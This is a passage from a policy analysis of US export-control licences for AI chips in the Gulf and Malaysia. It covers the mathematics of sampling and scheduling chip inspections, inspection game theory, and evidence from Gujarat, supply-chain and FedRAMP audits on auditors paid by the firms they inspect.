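BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's military partnership with the US, its progress on export controls, and the May 2025 agreement between the two governments. It also noted that it has an export control officer in the country. In effect, the UAE government's assurances replaced the company's licence conditions.

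BIS's approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. By then the two must become US companies or apply again, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026). Emirati officials have reportedly promised that US investors will own most of G42, though its data centers would presumably still be run by the same people.

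The November 2026 rule on remote access restored one of the lost limits in a general form that also covers data centers in the UAE. Its threshold equals 800 of the chips in the Johor example, so Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts. The rule also repealed the Diffusion Rule, but this probably didn't affect the UAE list, because BIS created that list separately.

Saudi Arabia did not receive the same treatment in July. Humain still needs licences, and whatever terms it accepted in 2025 presumably still apply. Leber and colleagues expect the Saudis to ask for the same arrangement as the UAE.

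### The disclosed terms beside Supplement No. 10

In the table, "withheld" means that the public can't tell whether the licence has such a term or what the term requires. "Absent" means that BIS published the full text and the term is not in it.

| Item in the January 2025 standard | Microsoft's 2025 licences | G42 and Humain approvals, 2025 | UAE list, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on computing power | Disclosed by Microsoft | Disclosed | Absent |
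| Building and network security | Withheld | Withheld | Absent |
| Staff vetting | Withheld | Withheld | Absent |
| Limits on Chinese customers | Withheld | Withheld | Absent until November 2026 |
| Regular chip counts sent to BIS | Withheld | Withheld | Absent |
| Yearly outside assessment | Withheld | Withheld | Absent |
| Audits by US officials | Withheld | Withheld | Absent |
| Specific penalty for breach | Withheld | Withheld | Absent |

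Officials disclosed that some of the withheld terms existed. For example, they said the November 2025 approvals carried "rigorous security and reporting requirements", a phrase that could describe either a monthly count of serial numbers by a US official or a one-page annual letter from Humain.

### Secrecy and outside judgement

The Export Control Reform Act keeps licence information confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that disclosure is in the national interest. The usual argument for such a law is that companies won't be candid with regulators if competitors can read their plans. Keeping some terms secret also helps security, since a list of guard posts and camera positions would help a thief.

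These reasons don't explain what the Commerce Department chose to publish. It announced the buyers' names and the maximum number of chips, which are commercially sensitive, but not how often the chips would be counted. Publishing the interval between inspections would reveal no trade secret. It might help someone cheat by planning around the visits, but the operator is the most likely to cheat and already knows its own terms.

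BIS's January 2026 policy on chip sales to China restricts remote access by users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026). BIS has published no such limits for the Gulf licences.

Secrecy also weakened the debate over the July 2026 rule, which readers can't settle because they don't know which conditions ended or whether G42 had met them. Leber and colleagues argue that the US gave up valuable control and got no visible security commitments in return. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, called some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate and said the change would strengthen AI security.

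Critics in Congress had asked for more openness from the start. In May 2025, a group of Senate Democrats wrote to the Commerce and State Departments urging more scrutiny of the Gulf deals. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, expressed concern after Microsoft announced its licences. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee later wrote that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had built close ties with companies linked to the Chinese military, including Huawei.

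Some of the criticism concerns money. The July rule provides for favorable review of licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor. MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family to make a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule. A government with a possible conflict of interest has more reason than most to publish the security terms, though none of this shows that the terms were weak.

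Research institutes that favor the Gulf partnerships have also called for openness. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) supports expanding AI infrastructure in the region and recommends publishing the requirements as part of a clear roadmap for exports. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends formal oversight and a common framework in place of separate deals.

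The companies say their record should reassure people. Smith said in November 2025 that G42 had made "enormous progress" on the systems it needed to comply with US law, according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*. G42's spokesperson told Semafor that its security measures provide "verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse". They may be right, and Microsoft in particular has a lot to lose from a breach. But the public can't verify that assurance because it can't see the terms or the test results.

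The Export Control Reform Act gives the responsible congressional committees access to licence information if the chairman or the senior minority member asks for it. Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, could therefore request the licence conditions, but the law would generally stop her from making them public.

The April 2027 deadline gives BIS an easier way to publish terms. If G42 applies again, the Commerce Secretary will have 30 days to decide whether to approve the company and for what. The UAE list already has a column for the scope of each company's authorization, and BIS could use it to state how often G42 must account for its chips and to whom.

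## The mathematics of detecting missing chips by inspection

How often an operator should have to account for its chips depends partly on the probability that an inspection will detect a loss. An inspector who visits the Johor firm will open only some of its servers, will be away for most of the year, and may overlook a theft even when there at the right time. Calculating how much each limit lowers the probability of detection requires first deciding how large a loss matters and how soon it should be detected.

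### How many servers to open

Suppose a site should hold N servers and d of them have gone. An inspector picks n serial numbers at random from the shipping list and looks for each one. The theft comes to light if at least one of the n is missing, so the detection probability is one minus the chance that the inspector happened to pick only servers that are still there:

P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

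C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. When n is small compared with N, the simpler formula 1 − (1 − d/N)^n gives almost the same answer.

If 20 of 1,000 servers are missing, an inspector who checks 50 at random has about a 64 percent chance of discovering that at least one is gone. Reaching 95 percent takes 138 checks, because each extra check adds less than the one before. The number of checks needed depends heavily on how many servers are missing.

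| Servers missing from 1,000 | Servers to check for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 5 | 450 |
| 20 | 138 |
| 100 | 29 |

The size of the site matters much less. If 2 percent of the servers are missing, the inspector needs 148 checks at a site with 10,000 servers and 78 at a site with 100. Large sites therefore need fewer checks per chip.

The Johor firm's 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers, so a sale of 200 chips empties 25 of them, and the inspector needs 140 checks. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a study of nuclear sites for the European Commission, estimates that checking one seal on a storage cask takes about five minutes. Paperwork leaves only two or three hours of a one-day visit for such checks. At that pace, an inspector in Johor would check about 30 servers in a day and have a 46 percent chance of finding at least one of the 25 emptied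 servers. All 140 checks would take about five days.

These figures assume that the inspector opens the server cases, since a thief can leave emptied ones in the racks. Stripping 25 servers completely is harder to detect than taking one chip from each of 200. In the second case, an inspector would need to open only 18 servers to have a 95 percent chance of finding one with a chip missing.

### Sampling every exported chip at once

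Officials can also treat all exported chips as one pool. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security that Grunewald co-wrote, proposes that BIS keep a registry of chips, draw serial numbers at random and ask owners to mail those chips to a US commercial office abroad. For a stock of S chips with d missing, the number of checks is

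n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − d/S)

If smugglers have taken 10,000 of a million chips abroad, 229 random checks give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. BIS would need about 460 checks a year to have that chance in each six-month period. These numbers are the same whether the 10,000 chips came from one warehouse or from 50 sites that lost 200 each.

This supports the argument in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that random audits of a chip register would probably catch diversion, because a frontier training run needs so many chips. The argument holds for losses in the thousands, but if only the Johor firm's 200 chips were missing, 229 checks would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding one. BIS would need about 11,500 checks for a 90 percent chance.

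BIS could instead send the requests to the Johor firm alone. About 148 requests every six months would give a 95 percent chance of exposing the loss of 200 chips. At CNAS's estimate of $200 a request, this would cost roughly $60,000 a year, far less than the $6 million of missing hardware. Disruption is a bigger problem than cost, since the firm would have to pull about 3 percent of its chips each year. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 chips at a US supercomputing center, where staff physically replaced only about 0.45 percent a year because of faults.

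### Fixed dates and random dates

If BIS inspects once a year on a fixed date, a theft on a random day goes undiscovered for six months on average and twelve at most. The average applies to a burglar who doesn't know the inspection date. The firm's own directors do know it, so if they meant to sell the servers, they would do so the day after an inspection, and the sale would go undiscovered for about a year.

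Now suppose that BIS visits at random, at an average rate of r visits a year, and that a visit is equally likely on any day regardless of when the last one took place. In a short interval s, the chance of no visit is about 1 − rs. Multiplying these chances over a longer time t gives exp(−rt), so the probability that BIS finds a loss within t is

P = 1 − exp(−rt)

For a 95 percent chance of detection, rt must be about 3. Reaching that chance within half a year takes six visits a year, which gives an average delay of two months.

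But two visits a year at fixed six-month intervals would be certain to find the same loss within six months, with a third of the effort. Random timing is worth the extra effort only when the operator can replace or return the missing chips before a visit it knows about. The table compares schedules, assuming that every visit finds all the chips missing that day and that the operator knows any fixed dates in advance.

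| Schedule | Longest delay | Chance of finding a lasting loss within six months | Chance of finding chips lent out for one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed visit a year | 12 months | None, if the theft follows the visit | None |
| Two fixed visits a year | 6 months | Certain | None |
| Six fixed visits a year | 2 months | Certain | None |
| Two random visits a year | No limit | 63 percent | 15 percent |
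| Six random visits a year | No limit | 95 percent | 39 percent |

Random visits set no upper limit on how long missing chips can go undetected, and a site could by chance go a year without a visit. Visits on fixed dates don't deter an operator from lending its chips to a neighbor between counts. BIS could require a full count on a known date every year and add a few visits on random days. Nuclear inspectors already work roughly this way.

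### Visits that miss the theft

Inspectors also fail on the day. If each visit catches an existing theft with probability q, the random-visit formula becomes

P = 1 − exp(−rqt)

and the number of visits needed rises by a factor of 1/q. At q = 0.2, BIS needs 30 visits a year to one site for a 95 percent chance of detection within six months. With the 30-server sample in Johor, where q is 0.46, it needs 13.

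Weak visits also remove most of the advantage of fixed dates. With q = 0.2, a fixed schedule needs 14 visits every six months, or 28 a year, which is only slightly fewer than a random schedule needs.

These calculations assume that misses are independent, so an inspector who overlooks a theft in March has the same chance of finding it in May. This is often false. Suppose one scheme in five is the kind that any visit would expose, and the other four rely on a trick that no visit exposes. The average q is still 0.2, but BIS would catch only 20 percent of the schemes, instead of 95, even if it sent an inspector 30 times a year.

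Combining different kinds of check in one visit helps more than repeating one kind. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that if two checks fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their individual chances of failing. An inspector who opens a sample of servers might miss a theft half the time, and comparing the firm's repair claims with the manufacturer's records might miss it 40 percent of the time. Doing both would miss it 20 percent of the time, so q rises to 0.8 and seven or eight random visits a year are enough.

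### The estimate of 70 visits a month

Grunewald proposes 70 inspections a month per million chips, intended to give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. The summary of the proposal does not include the number of sites assumed, but it can be estimated from these figures.

Seventy visits a month is 840 a year, enough for six random visits to each of 140 sites with about 7,100 chips each. Visiting larger sites more often reduces the number of visits needed. Suppose a million chips sit in 50 sites of 16,000 and 125 sites of 1,600. Six visits to each site would take 1,050 visits a year. Visiting each large site eight times a year and each small site three or four times would take 833, the fewest that would still protect 95 percent of chips on average. That is 69 a month, very close to Grunewald's figure, so the estimate is consistent with 100 to 200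 sites per million chips.

Under this schedule, the chance of detection within six months is 98 percent at a large site and 82 percent at a small one, a difference the average doesn't show. A smuggler who understood the schedule would therefore buy chips from small sites.

The calculation also assumes that a single visit shows whether a given chip is missing. That is reasonable when an operator has emptied the whole site or removed entire servers, because an auditor who counts servers will notice. But if a single chip has been taken from inside a server, an auditor who opens 30 of the 2,000 servers at a large site has a 1.5 percent chance of finding the theft. Grunewald's 95 percent is therefore far too high for small thefts.

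Grunewald puts the cost of the program at 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase value, which implies a price of $50,000 a chip. The fee of about $3,000 a visit is plausible for a local auditor who checks 30 servers. CNAS put the full annual cost of one government employee at about $300,000, or roughly $1,300 per working day, so an auditor who lives near Johor could spend a day on site and a day on paperwork for about $2,700. A five-day visit that covers 140 servers would cost about $8,000, and more if the auditor flew in.

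Even large errors in these estimates would not make the program expensive. If visits cost $15,000 each and caught only one theft in five, the 4,200 visits needed each year would cost $63 million, about an eighth of one percent of what the chips cost. Finding enough inspectors would be harder. At six working days a visit, 4,200 visits would require more than 100 full-time inspectors for each million chips. Even the 840 visits in the original estimate are more than half the number of checks that BIS now makes on all the goods it controls.

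### Schedules when the operator is watching

The formulas so far take the date of the theft as given. Game theorists instead assume that the operator chooses it with the inspector's schedule in mind. Mathematicians began studying such inspection games in the 1960s to analyze arms control, according to the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

*On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) exactly solves a simple version with one interim visit during the year and a complete count at the end. The operator wants the longest delay between theft and discovery, and the inspector wants the shortest. No fixed visit date is stable, because each side would change its plan if it knew the other's.

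Suppose the visit can fall only at the end of the first, second or third quarter. The inspector's best plan is to choose the first with probability 1/3, the second with probability 1/2 and the third with probability 1/6. An operator who steals on 1 January then waits one, two or three quarters for an inspection, and the average wait is 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months. The average is the same for an operator who steals at the end of March or June, too late for a visit on that same day, and no other date gives a longer one.

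If the inspector can visit on any day, the best random schedule cuts the average delay in detecting a theft to about 0.37 of a year, or 4.4 months. A visit on a known date in the middle of the year would allow a delay of six months. In Krieger's solution, the inspector never visits after about mid-August, because the year-end count will soon reveal any later theft.

That gain depends on the operator committing to a date in advance, but a data-center manager can wait until the inspector has come and gone, then steal chips the next day. Avenhaus and Krieger found that the delay then goes back up to six months with one interim visit. With two visits, it is four months, compared with about two and a half if the operator can't react. Evenly spaced, announced visits would give the same six- and four-month delays. For a site with one interim visit a year, Avenhaus and Krieger recommended, as a safe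 choice, a date that the inspectors could announce.

An unreliable interim visit lengthens the delay before a theft is discovered and changes the best date for the visit. Suppose the visit misses a theft with probability β and the count at the end of the year is certain to find it. The longest average delay across possible theft dates is then minimized when the visit takes place a fraction (1 − β)/(2 − β) of the way through the year. A perfect visit should therefore take place in the middle of the year. A visit that catches one theft in five should take place at the end of February, and an operator who chooses the best time to steal can still expect ten months before discovery.

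The recommendation to announce the inspection date is weaker for AI chips than it looks, because it assumes that announcing a visit doesn't make the inspector more likely to miss something.

### What would deter the operator

Catching a theft early matters for recovering the chips, but preventing theft depends on what the operator expects to gain and lose. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) defines inspections as a deterrent when the operator can expect to do worse by breaking the rules than by following them.

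If the operator keeps the profit G even when caught, and getting caught costs it L, inspections deter when P × L is greater than G. Suppose the Johor firm could make $3 million by selling 200 chips at a markup and buying replacements. If getting caught would cost it $30 million in lost shipments and fines, a detection probability just over 10 percent is enough to deter it, and the one-day visit with 30 checks exceeds that. For a shell company with $1 million in assets and no plan to trade next year, even certain detection would not be enough. In that case, requiring a deposit or an insurer's guarantee before delivery would do more than doubling the number of visits.

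Avenhaus and Krieger used detection time in their games partly because nobody had estimated the gains and losses from diverting nuclear material. For chips, officials could estimate these gains and losses reasonably well from black-market prices and the operator's accounts.

Announcing the odds of a visit can deter violations. *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016) analyzes games in which an inspector who publicly commits to a random schedule can induce the operator to behave legally as long as inspections remain. But if a licence provides for exactly two visits a year and both have taken place by the end of May, the operator knows it won't be inspected for the next seven months. Random visits at a constant rate avoid this problem, because a visit yesterday doesn't make one tomorrow any less likely. BIS should therefore not publish a yearly quota for each site, though it could safely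 publish the rate.

Inspectors can also deter violations by inspecting operators with poor records more often. *Harnessing Enforcement Leverage at the Border to Minimize Biological Risk from International Live Species Trade*, a working paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, models inspections of live plants entering the United States. In the model, concentrating inspections on exporters with past violations cut the rate of infested shipments that got through by about one-fifth, compared with inspecting all exporters equally. Exporters took more care partly because a violation led to more inspections later.

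Plant exporters ship repeatedly, so a bad record affects their later shipments. A chip buyer might comply for two years, earn a low inspection rate and then sell all its chips at once. BIS would therefore need to keep a minimum inspection rate for operators with clean records, particularly those with many chips and few other assets.

### The goals of nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, decided decades ago what counts as a serious loss. Its safeguards agreements call for timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, each roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb. The agency bases its detection deadlines on how long the country would need to turn the material into weapon parts. Avenhaus and Krieger give detection times of 7 to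 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium and three months for spent reactor fuel.

At the German storage sites for spent fuel in the study, inspectors take a full inventory once a year and make routine visits every three months. The IAEA also planned four unannounced inspections a year across Germany's 16 such sites, so each site had a one-in-four chance of receiving one in a given year. The system can rely on so few unannounced inspections because seals and cameras cover the months between visits. But one cask may hold enough plutonium for a bomb, so even a single broken seal matters, and sampling has only a modest chance of finding it. An inspector who has time to check 30 seals at a site with 100 casks has a 30 percent chance of picking the only broken one.

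Nobody has set an equivalent quantity for AI chips. CNAS wrote in 2023 that smuggling into China should ideally stay in the tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what one AI laboratory needs. Its inspection program, however, aimed to detect losses of 10,000 chips. Detecting a loss of 100 chips in a million with the same 90 percent confidence would take about 23,000 inspections instead of 229.

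A deadline is also harder to set, because chips do not become dangerous at a single moment. The Johor firm's cluster could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 154 days, so a program that allows six months for detection could discover that the whole cluster was missing after the buyer had finished the model. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss within 60 days, BIS would need about 18 random visits a year, assuming a visit would always reveal it. A loss of 200 chips is less urgent, since in six months they could perform only about 2 percent of the same run.

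Numbered seals on server cases would be worth copying, because they would let an inspector confirm, without switching the machines off, that nobody had opened the cases. Technicians would break some seals during repairs, but at the failure rate Avellar cites, the Johor firm would replace only about 45 chips a year, and an inspector could investigate every replacement. If the rate were nearer the 5 percent that CNAS estimated for similar chips under heavy use, there would be about 500 replacements a year, and false repairs would be easier to hide.

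### When the operator prepares for the visit

An honest operator's preparations make no difference to the formulas. A dishonest operator can undermine almost every assumption behind them.

Random sampling works only if the operator doesn't know in advance which servers the inspector will choose. An inspector who emails the list a week ahead gives the operator a week to make sure the 140 servers on it are in their racks. The inspector should draw the sample on arrival, from the chip seller's shipping records. The operator's own inventory may not list chips it has sold, for example because it has written them off as broken.

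The formulas also assume that a missing server stays missing, but a firm with two sites and a few days' notice can truck servers from one to the other between inspections. Comparing serial numbers from the two sites would expose the move unless the firm has copied the labels. Inspecting both sites on the same day would expose it even if the labels were copied.

A label doesn't prove what is inside the case, either. Prosecutors in a 2026 US case allege that smugglers staged an inspection using non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. If a third of dishonest operators could obtain such replicas, inspectors who only read labels could never catch more than two-thirds of dishonest operators, however many labels they read or how often they visited. Avellar suggests using serial numbers as a quick screen, then verifying the identity of switched-on chips through their built-in cryptographic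 keys, a test that a non-working replica would fail. This takes longer, but testing a sample of 30 chips this way is more useful than reading 1,250 labels.

Short notice makes it harder for an operator to hide missing chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends inspections that rely heavily on random samples and often take place at random times with short notice. Under Avellar's version of the mail-in plan, a chip would have to reach a nearby US office within 24 to 48 hours, which leaves little time to bring one back from another country. A firm could still send a different chip with a forged identifier, so the office would need staff who could detect the forgery.

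Inspectors can't sample chips that were never listed. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the sites that Iraq had declared, and Avellar writes that this contributed to their failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. It projects that further tracing will account for most of the rest and leave about a million unexplained. Chips that smugglers take from a warehouse before delivery add to that number, but inspectors wouldn't find them missing from any rack.

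Every formula here also assumes that the inspector opens the randomly selected servers and reports any that are empty. An auditor at a private firm whose next contract depends on the operator might instead open the servers that are easiest to reach.

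## Experiments and field studies on auditors paid by those they audit

Under Supplement No. 10, the Johor firm would have picked its own assessor from the 3PAOs that FedRAMP recognizes, negotiated the price and paid. If it disliked the result, it could have hired a different firm the next year. Cloud companies hire their FedRAMP assessors this way, and most private certification works similarly. An assessor who reports a serious failing risks losing a client it would probably have kept by reporting nothing.

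Palmarozzo's Harvard dissertation, *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (2023), distinguishes shilling, in which an auditor covers up a client's wrongdoing, from shirking, in which an auditor cuts corners and may never notice the wrongdoing. Hiring an auditor with no ties to the operator reduces the temptation to shill, but it can make shirking worse, because an unsupervised outsider can more easily get away with a hurried visit.

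### The Gujarat experiment

The best controlled evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit yearly environmental audits, and every plant in the experiment had to hire a private firm as its auditor. The auditor had to visit in three seasons, sample the air and waste water, and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The safeguards looked strong on paper. The regulator certified audit teams, recertified them every two years, and could strike off firms that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

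Nobody involved thought the audits were reliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping tests.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. They took all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit and put about half, chosen at random, into a new system. The rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system changed four things:

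1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
3. Engineering colleges, which could not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' got 52,500 rupees an audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

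Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some plants that hired their own auditors, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors hid about two-thirds of the violations. The colleges found that 44 percent of readings exceeded the legal limit, but the auditors reported that only about 15 percent did. For airborne particles, the figures were 59 percent and 7 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Auditors also reported readings just under the limit for some very clean plants, probably because inventing a passing number was cheaper than taking a sample.

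The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors still reported 39 percent of particle readings as just under the limit, while the colleges found 14 percent in that range.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, or 0.11 to 0.14 lower when extreme readings are capped. The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations, so honest reports gave mainly the worst polluters a reason to clean up. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one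 and a half times the limit.

### Why the auditors changed

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them directly, so the improvement can't come only from more honest firms volunteering for the new system.

The trial tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed, but two results offer clues. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, although this comparison is over time, not randomized. Soon after a college checked one of their clients, auditors also became more accurate at plants that hired them directly, which suggests that fear of a second visit matters even without a bonus.

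Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, auditors could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with re-checks. And an auditor assigned at random will still skip tests if the fee doesn't cover them.

### From factories to data centers

Chip counts are easier to re-check than chimney emissions. Emissions change from day to day, so an auditor whose reading differs from the college's re-check can blame the production schedule. In a data center, a re-check can establish whether a particular server is in its rack, and the operator should have a record of any server moved between the two visits.

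Re-checks catch fewer false reports when violations are rare. In Gujarat, invented clean results were often wrong, so a re-check could expose them. If only one data center in 50 has lost any chips, an auditor who reports a full count without visiting will be right 49 times out of 50. Re-checking a fifth of the reports would then expose that auditor about once in every 250 reports.

BIS could address this by planting errors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by the economist David Rahman, who proposes that whoever hires a monitor should change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it. For chips, BIS could add to the auditor's list a few serial numbers that the manufacturer never shipped to the site. An auditor who reported finding those chips can't have checked the serial numbers. This would catch lazy auditors but not corrupt ones, who could ask the operator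 which numbers were false.

Bribes are a bigger worry for chips than for waste water because the operator has more to gain. If the Johor firm expects to make $3 million by selling 200 chips, it can afford to offer an auditor $300,000. If BIS re-checks a fifth of visits, and opening 30 servers in each re-check gives it a 46 percent chance of finding the theft, the auditor's risk of exposure is about 9 percent. At that risk, refusing the bribe makes financial sense only for an auditor with more than $3.3 million to lose. A local firm that makes 100 visits a year at $3,000 each earns $300,000 a year. A global inspection company has far more to lose, but the employee who takes the bribe doesn't bear the company's loss.

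The regulators' powers differ too. In the year before the trial, the Gujarat regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10 percent of the plants in the study. BIS can't cut off a data center's power in Johor, but it can refuse the next shipment of chips, which matters much more to a firm that is still growing than to one that is about to close. The trial also covered only small and medium-sized plants in one state, and its two years may have been too short for the colleges and the auditors to start colluding.

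For these reasons, the 80 percent reduction should not be expected to carry over to data centers. But the same firms wrote different reports under different terms, and that finding is much harder to dismiss as local. BIS would have proposed to send chips abroad under the terms that produced the worse reports.

### Supply-chain auditors

Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to check working conditions in their suppliers' factories, and sometimes the supplier pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 such audits by one large auditing firm, covering almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when the team included someone who had audited that factory before, when its members had less experience or training,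 and when they were all men.

The researchers had no independent readings like those the colleges took in Gujarat, so they could count only the violations that auditors wrote down. Factories that pay for their own audits may have fewer recorded violations because they are better run. But the result is in the same direction as in Gujarat, where the independent readings show that auditors were hiding violations.

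Short and colleagues explain the effect of familiar auditors partly by habit. People look again where they found something last time, and they may come to see things as the managers do. An auditor who found untidy badge records at the Johor site one year might well spend the next visit checking badge records and never open the servers.

Palmarozzo's data come from a single clothing brand that used both its own employees and outside firms as auditors. The employees recorded more violations than the outside firms did. The outside firms recorded more in markets where the brand's employees also worked, and when a different firm had done the previous audit. Switching firms increased recorded violations beyond the effect of sending a different person. In chip exports, BIS is in roughly the brand's position, because it wants to know the truth and doesn't depend on the operator for income. A few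 visits by BIS officials in each country might therefore improve the work of private auditors there.

She also found that auditors of quality management systems detected fewer faults remotely than in person. BIS should be wary of letting an auditor count the Johor firm's servers over a video link, even though this would save the cost of a flight.

### Announced and unannounced visits

Even an honest auditor may see a site in better order than usual if the operator knows the date of the visit. Melcher, Lehnert and colleagues, in *Unannounced Audits in the Food Industry*, studied 56 food companies, mostly German, that had failed an unannounced spot check in 2014 or 2015. Of these, 51 had met at least 95 percent of the requirements in an earlier, announced certification audit. For the 53 companies whose two reports the researchers could compare, 55 percent of the faults that led to failure did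 not appear in the earlier report, even in a similar form.

The study can't show how often announced audits miss something, because it looked only at companies that failed, and because months usually passed between the two visits, so some of the faults may have been new. But more than half of the companies surveyed said they spent several weeks preparing for an announced audit. Seventy-seven percent of auditors said unannounced visits better reflect daily routine, while 60 percent of companies thought the two kinds were equally good.

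The Gujarat auditors made appointments under both the old and new systems, so a plant could have run its filters on the day of the visit and switched them off afterwards. Since the new system closed most of the gap between the auditors' readings and the colleges' readings, appointments probably explain only a small part of the false reports. Appointments could matter more in chip audits, because a firm with a week's notice can borrow servers from another site.

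Unannounced visits also cause practical problems. Food companies worried that nobody suitable would be on site, and nearly a third of the auditors said they sometimes couldn't find a contact abroad who spoke the right language. At a data center, someone with authority to open server cases would have to be on call. Private auditors based in Malaysia could make such visits more easily than US officials, since they could drive to Johor without arranging the trip through an embassy.

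### Security assessors

Assessors of cloud services are the closest existing model for the audits in Supplement No. 10, and they provide a clear example of this conflict of interest. GCC High is a set of Microsoft office services for US agencies and contractors with sensitive data. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that Coalfire and Kratos, two firms Microsoft hired to assess GCC High, privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on such concerns in confidence if they didn't want to raise them with clients or put them in official reports.

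Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully examine, and says it stands by its recommendation of GCC High. FedRAMP's reviewers thought Kratos should have pressed Microsoft harder, so FedRAMP put the firm on a corrective action plan, which can end in loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training. GSA says the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards.

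Microsoft told ProPublica that Kratos had also played two roles, guiding the company through its first authorizations and then carrying out the annual assessments.

FedRAMP's reviewers noticed the gaps because they read the file themselves and asked for diagrams, which Microsoft did not supply in the detail they wanted. They authorized the service anyway in December 2024, largely because agencies were already using it. Supplement No. 10 did not provide for a reviewer who could request such diagrams or a confidential way for assessors to raise concerns.

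Changing how assessors are paid would not solve every problem, because assessors can also be deceived. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced the indictment of a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture. Prosecutors allege that she hid a cloud platform's weaknesses from its assessors and told colleagues to conceal them during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which faces no charges, says it reported the matter to the government itself.

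A more extreme allegation concerns Delve, a start-up that sells software for obtaining security certifications. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused the company of faking evidence and of writing auditors' conclusions that audit firms approved without a real review (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). Sherry's article in the business magazine Inc., *The Delve Scandal*, reports that several clients announced they were leaving. Delve disputes the claims and says its reports resemble one another because the industry uses standard templates. Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, reports in a blog post also titled *The Delve Scandal* (2026) that the start-up investor Y Combinator asked Delve to leave its program in early April.

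Neither an anonymous post nor a vendor's blog is strong evidence, but the accusation is plausible because the Gujarat trial showed that certified auditors sometimes invent results. BIS would need to investigate this risk before accepting commercial reports, such as SOC 2, in place of its own standard.

### The proposal for private export auditors

The IAPS proposal would require importers to hire private auditors, accredited by BIS, to audit the custody of their chips. Grunewald suggests that BIS impose this duty either as a condition of a licence or in return for a licence exemption. The auditor would submit a chip inspection plan to BIS for approval and report any evidence of a violation. BIS could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its plan. Large accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, chip manufacturers and new specialist firms could apply for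 accreditation.

The proposal is much better suited to finding missing chips than the yearly attestation in Supplement No. 10, because someone would go and look for them. But the client would pick a firm from an official list and agree on a price with it, which resembles the arrangement in Gujarat, where plants hired their own auditors. Gujarat also had accreditation and a penalty for false reports.

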